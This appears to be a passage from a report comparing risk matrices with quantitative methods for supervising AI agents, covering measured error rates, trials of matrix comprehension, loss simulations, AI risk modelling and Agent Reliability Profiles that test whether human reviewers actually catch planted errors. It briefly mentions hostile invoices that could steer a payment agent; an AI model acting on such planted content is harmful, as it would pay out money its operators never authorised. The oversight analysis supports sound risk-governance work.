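Without any estimate of likelihood, the assessor couldn't rule out reviews even for a $50 error, because they would be worthwhile if the agent made that error one time in five.

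Leveson objects that people tend to underestimate the likelihood of unfamiliar failures, because they judge an event by how easily they can think of a way for it to happen. If the agent's true error rate were 20% instead of the assumed 2% or less, the company would wrongly skip reviews for errors costing between $25 and $250. Leveson would still have assessors estimate likelihood, but only after working through the possible causes and controls.

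A company can measure the rate only if the agent repeats a narrow task many times and someone can find out whether each result was right. The refund agent meets both conditions, and so does an agent like Cyber Sierra's, which answers hundreds of similar questions that staff can check against documents. Dayos could calculate a rate from its audits of simple IT tickets, though IMDA doesn't publish a rate for Dayos or Cyber Sierra.

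Estimating how often an agent makes errors requires knowing the outcomes of its actions as well as the actions themselves. For example, employees have little reason to report excessive access, so a log of access requests could show no errors even if the agent made many.

An agent that does many kinds of work doesn't have a single meaningful error rate. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents around the clock across almost all of its functions, including software development and marketing. An average error rate across them wouldn't describe any one task, so the company would have to measure tasks separately, or rate them by severity and controls.

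A company can use a measured error rate to decide how much supervision an agent needs against ordinary errors. The invoice agent's rate of 1 in 1,000 would be a sound basis for that decision, but it wouldn't include the hostile invoices. Those need a separate rating based on what the agent reads and how much it can pay.

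## Whether grids improve decisions, and the case for numbers instead

A grid with every flaw described so far can still be useful if its users would make worse decisions without it. Only a comparison can show whether they would. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that risk matrices improve risk decisions. Krisper found little or no evidence that they work, and what there was consisted only of arguments. One reason for the lack of evidence is that people seldom go back to check assessments, because years can pass before the event in question and the assessors have often left the company by then.

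### Two trials of how people read a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, by Holly Sutherland and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether grids improve decisions. It describes two online experiments with members of the British public, but these measured understanding, which doesn't guarantee good decisions.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people read about two flood risks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four displays: a standard five-by-five matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph. The likelihood categories came from Britain's National Risk Register, and each covered chances about five times higher than the one below. Eighteen questions tested whether people could compare risks on such a scale, for instance by judging which of two risks had fallen more.

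People who saw the standard matrix answered 7.6 questions correctly on average, compared with 7.2 for those who read the paragraph, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who saw the matrix with growing cells did reliably better than those who read the paragraph, and they averaged just 7.75. The displays held only one or two risks, so a matrix might help more when there are many to compare.

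The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the scales. Some people saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the previous one. The average score was 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the 1-to-625 labels. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read directly from the 1-to-625 labels, but most of the gain remained without those questions.

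The new numbers also helped people who saw no matrix. The best text version scored 10.9, almost the same as the best matrix at 11.1, so the labels seem to have mattered more than the grid.

An agent scheme whose levels rise tenfold at each step could copy this by printing 1, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Those labels would be misleading for CBRA, whose levels have no such spacing. Sutherland and colleagues also warn that such numbers can make a rough assessment look exact.

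In the first experiment's only decision task, people chose whether a council should lower a flood's likelihood or its impact by one category, at the same cost. They chose impact about 55% of the time, and the display made no difference.

### What a test of an agent grid would measure

An agent grid should pass two tests. Different assessors should put the same agent in the same tier, and agents in the tiers it rates as riskier should turn out to cause larger losses.

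The illustrative and simulated cases offered for ARC, Bara's delegation table and *Recursive Governance* can't show either. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) treat both questions as open for their own scheme in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft. They propose to start by having institutions classify the same example agents and comparing the results.

Comparing tiers with losses should be easier for agents than for oil wells, because agents act so often. A company can check a random sample of actions from every tier, including the unreviewed one. If an agent takes 20,000 unreviewed actions a month, a 5% sample gives 1,000 checks. That sample would contain about 10 errors if the error rate were 1% and about 30 if it were 3%, so one month would usually be enough to distinguish the two rates. The grid works if the average expected loss is below the break-even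 point for a review in the unreviewed tier and above it in the approval tier.

Krisper recommends comparing a method's predictions with those of other methods. For an agent grid, the simplest comparison is with a rule based on severity alone. If the grid predicts losses no better than that rule, rating likelihood was wasted effort.

### Ranges instead of categories

Krisper would drop the categories altogether and have assessors estimate a plausible range for each quantity, such as the error rate and the loss per error. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any given amount. Managers compare the curve with their risk appetite, the losses they are prepared to accept at each probability.

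Suppose an agent places 2,000 stock orders a year for a chain of shops. The team is 90% sure that it gets between 0.5% and 4% of orders wrong, and 90% sure that a wrong order costs between $500 and $8,000 on average. A buyer can check an order for $8 and catches 80% of errors, so a check breaks even when the expected loss on an order is $10.

Suppose the grid's middle bands are 1% to 10% for likelihood and $1,000 to $10,000 for severity. The team's central guesses, 1.4% and $2,000, put the agent in the middle cell, which is rated Medium, so a buyer must approve every order. Anyone who sees only the rating knows that the expected loss is between $10 and $1,000.

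**As a range.** Assume that the two quantities are unrelated and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The expected loss per order then has a 90% range of $5 to $160 and averages about $49. The chance that it exceeds the $10 break-even point is 84%. Leaving out year-to-year luck, the chances for a whole year are:

| Yearly loss from wrong orders | Chance of exceeding it without checks | Chance of exceeding it with checks |
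|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 84% | 29% |
| $50,000 | 55% | 8% |
| $100,000 | 29% | 2% |
| $250,000 | 8% | 0.2% |

If the owners will accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year, the agent needs the checks. They cost $16,000 a year and prevent about $79,000 of losses on average.

Both methods lead to the same decision here. They differ if a check costs $40 because the buyer has to phone the supplier. The break-even point is then $50, and the checks cost about as much as they save. The cell is still Medium, so the grid still requires approval.

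The range also shows whether more research is worthwhile. With the $8 check, knowing the expected loss exactly would save the company only about $960 a year, by letting it drop the checks if they proved unnecessary. With the $40 check, the same knowledge would be worth about $31,000 a year, so the team should study its wrong orders.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

Researchers have tried the same approach on much larger questions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate how much harm an AI model could add to the world, starting with cybercrime. Their method has six steps:

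1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. In cybercrime this gives 560 combinations, which they cut to the most relevant.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Pick a measurable sign of an AI model's ability, usually its score on a standard set of tasks.
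5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

As a made-up example, if 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, succeeded 1% of the time and did $500,000 of damage per success, they would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 2%, the total would be $30 million.

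Murray and colleagues argue that such figures let regulators set limits like those in aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Errors are also easier to detect in numerical forecasts than in verbal ones. If a model predicts ten times more damage and damage doesn't rise, someone has to revise the model, whereas a forecast of "significant" harm is compatible with almost any outcome. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers help identify the step in a scenario where a safeguard would help most, and that estimates can include a stated level of confidence.

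The method has had only limited checks so far. In one, the team sent an expert twelve probabilities, having deliberately falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, but this doesn't show that the other nine were right. The team also had language models play the experts, and the models' estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

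### Objections to numbers

The stock agent's average of $49 is an estimate based on two guessed ranges and the assumption that they are unrelated. If errors would also be more expensive when the error rate is high, the chance that checked orders lose more than $100,000 could rise from 2% to 7%, which is over the owners' limit. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn that people give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful, and concede that the methods are "only as valid as their assumptions".

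Adding detail to a risk model makes its assumptions harder to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most current models assume that none of the pairs are related. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, where participants doubted that the available data justify complex models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

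Murray and colleagues also expect their method to underestimate risks in which a few extreme cases cause most of the damage, because their ranges describe uncertainty about the average. The stock agent's figures have the same weakness, since one order for 10,000 pallets instead of ten could cost more than the whole year's estimate.

A second objection is that the data don't exist. According to Jackson and colleagues, test scores show whether an AI model has an ability but not how often anyone will use it to do harm. Incident reports are patchy and often don't record whether AI was involved. The catastrophes the risk models are meant to predict haven't happened, so nobody can compare the predictions with outcomes.

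Defenders of numbers can answer that a matrix needs the same data, because someone who rates a failure "Unlikely" has also guessed a probability without stating it. This reply works well for the stock agent, whose error rate the company can measure. It is weaker for catastrophes, where an honest probability range may be too wide to support a decision.

The hardest objection is that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favours familiar scenarios and could miss a new one, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles. Krisper also grants that a missing factor is hard to detect with either method.

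Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Such models can help people choose between safeguards, but they are less suited to showing that a system is safe. The researchers suggest building several models and comparing them. Two models may give very different damage estimates and still rank the same safeguard higher. The numbers then provide only a ranking, as a matrix is meant to, but readers can inspect the reasoning behind the models' ranking.

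### What matrices do well

A team could place 40 types of agent action in a risk matrix in an afternoon, while analyzing a single scenario with Murray and colleagues' method can take hard-to-find experts up to a month of part-time work. The extra work often wouldn't change the decision. For the stock agent with the $8 check, the matrix cell led to the right decision, and perfect information would have been worth only $960 a year.

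Engineers, lawyers and outside contractors can also fill in a matrix together without knowing any statistics, and anyone who disagrees can point to the cell they dispute. Few of them could find a mistake in a simulation. An agent also needs its permissions in advance, in a form that software can apply thousands of times a day, and a short table of actions and tiers works well for this.

Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, not abolishing them. That advice is easier to follow for an agent grid than for a ranking of hazards, because a grid with three tiers has only two boundaries to justify.

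This defence is strongest when cases lie far from those boundaries, and a team can't always tell from the grid whether they do. Krisper also repeats Douglas Hubbard's warning that merely discussing risks gives people a sense of achievement, whether or not their decisions improve.

A company can use both methods. It can estimate ranges for the few actions that are frequent, expensive or near a boundary, use the results to assign those actions to tiers, and give staff the finished table. It should keep the estimates so that it can change a tier when the cost of a review or the error rate changes.

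### Tiers that depend on evidence

Hsu and colleagues propose a different option between ratings and full quantification. Each agent would have a document, called an Agent Reliability Profile, that sets out what the agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those limits. The profile covers the agent's autonomy tier, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

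The tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed limits without prior approval. In T2 a person approves every material action, and in T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. An agent is classed as U, for unprofiled, when nobody has specified its limits or what happens when it can't continue. Such an agent gets no reliability claim, and the institution must fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

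The company's settings alone don't determine an agent's tier. An agent counts as T2 only if approval records show that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent is T3, whatever the software requires. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting harmless mistakes, like the wrong refunds in the earlier example. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%.

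Each of the four parts also has a level of assurance. Level 1 is based on the institution's own documents and settings, Level 2 on its own tests, and Level 3 on tests by an independent assessor. The overall level is the lowest of the four, so strong evidence about the agent's permissions can't make up for weak evidence about its reviewers.

The scheme also does not combine test results into one score. An agent that fails a required safety test gets no profile, however good its average performance. In the example, an agent that sorts alerts about possible money laundering may read case files, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. One invented fact in a draft counts as a failure. The profile lasts one month, or until someone makes a material change to the model, its tools or its controls.

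Much of this avoids the problems of risk matrices, because the profile has no likelihood axis and nobody multiplies ranks. The profile can show that an agent actually operates at T2, but it doesn't determine whether T2 is acceptable for that work, which a grid is meant to settle. The institution and its regulators still have to decide that, and they could use a severity rule or a range of expected losses.

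Some of the older difficulties remain. Someone has to decide how many rejections or caught errors distinguish real review from automatic approval, and Hsu and colleagues say these thresholds need field testing. Firms have a motive to describe their agents favourably, and at Levels 1 and 2 they assess themselves. Hsu and colleagues also ask which of their measures best predict real incidents. Until someone finds out, a profile is better evidence of how an agent is set up than of how much harm it will do.
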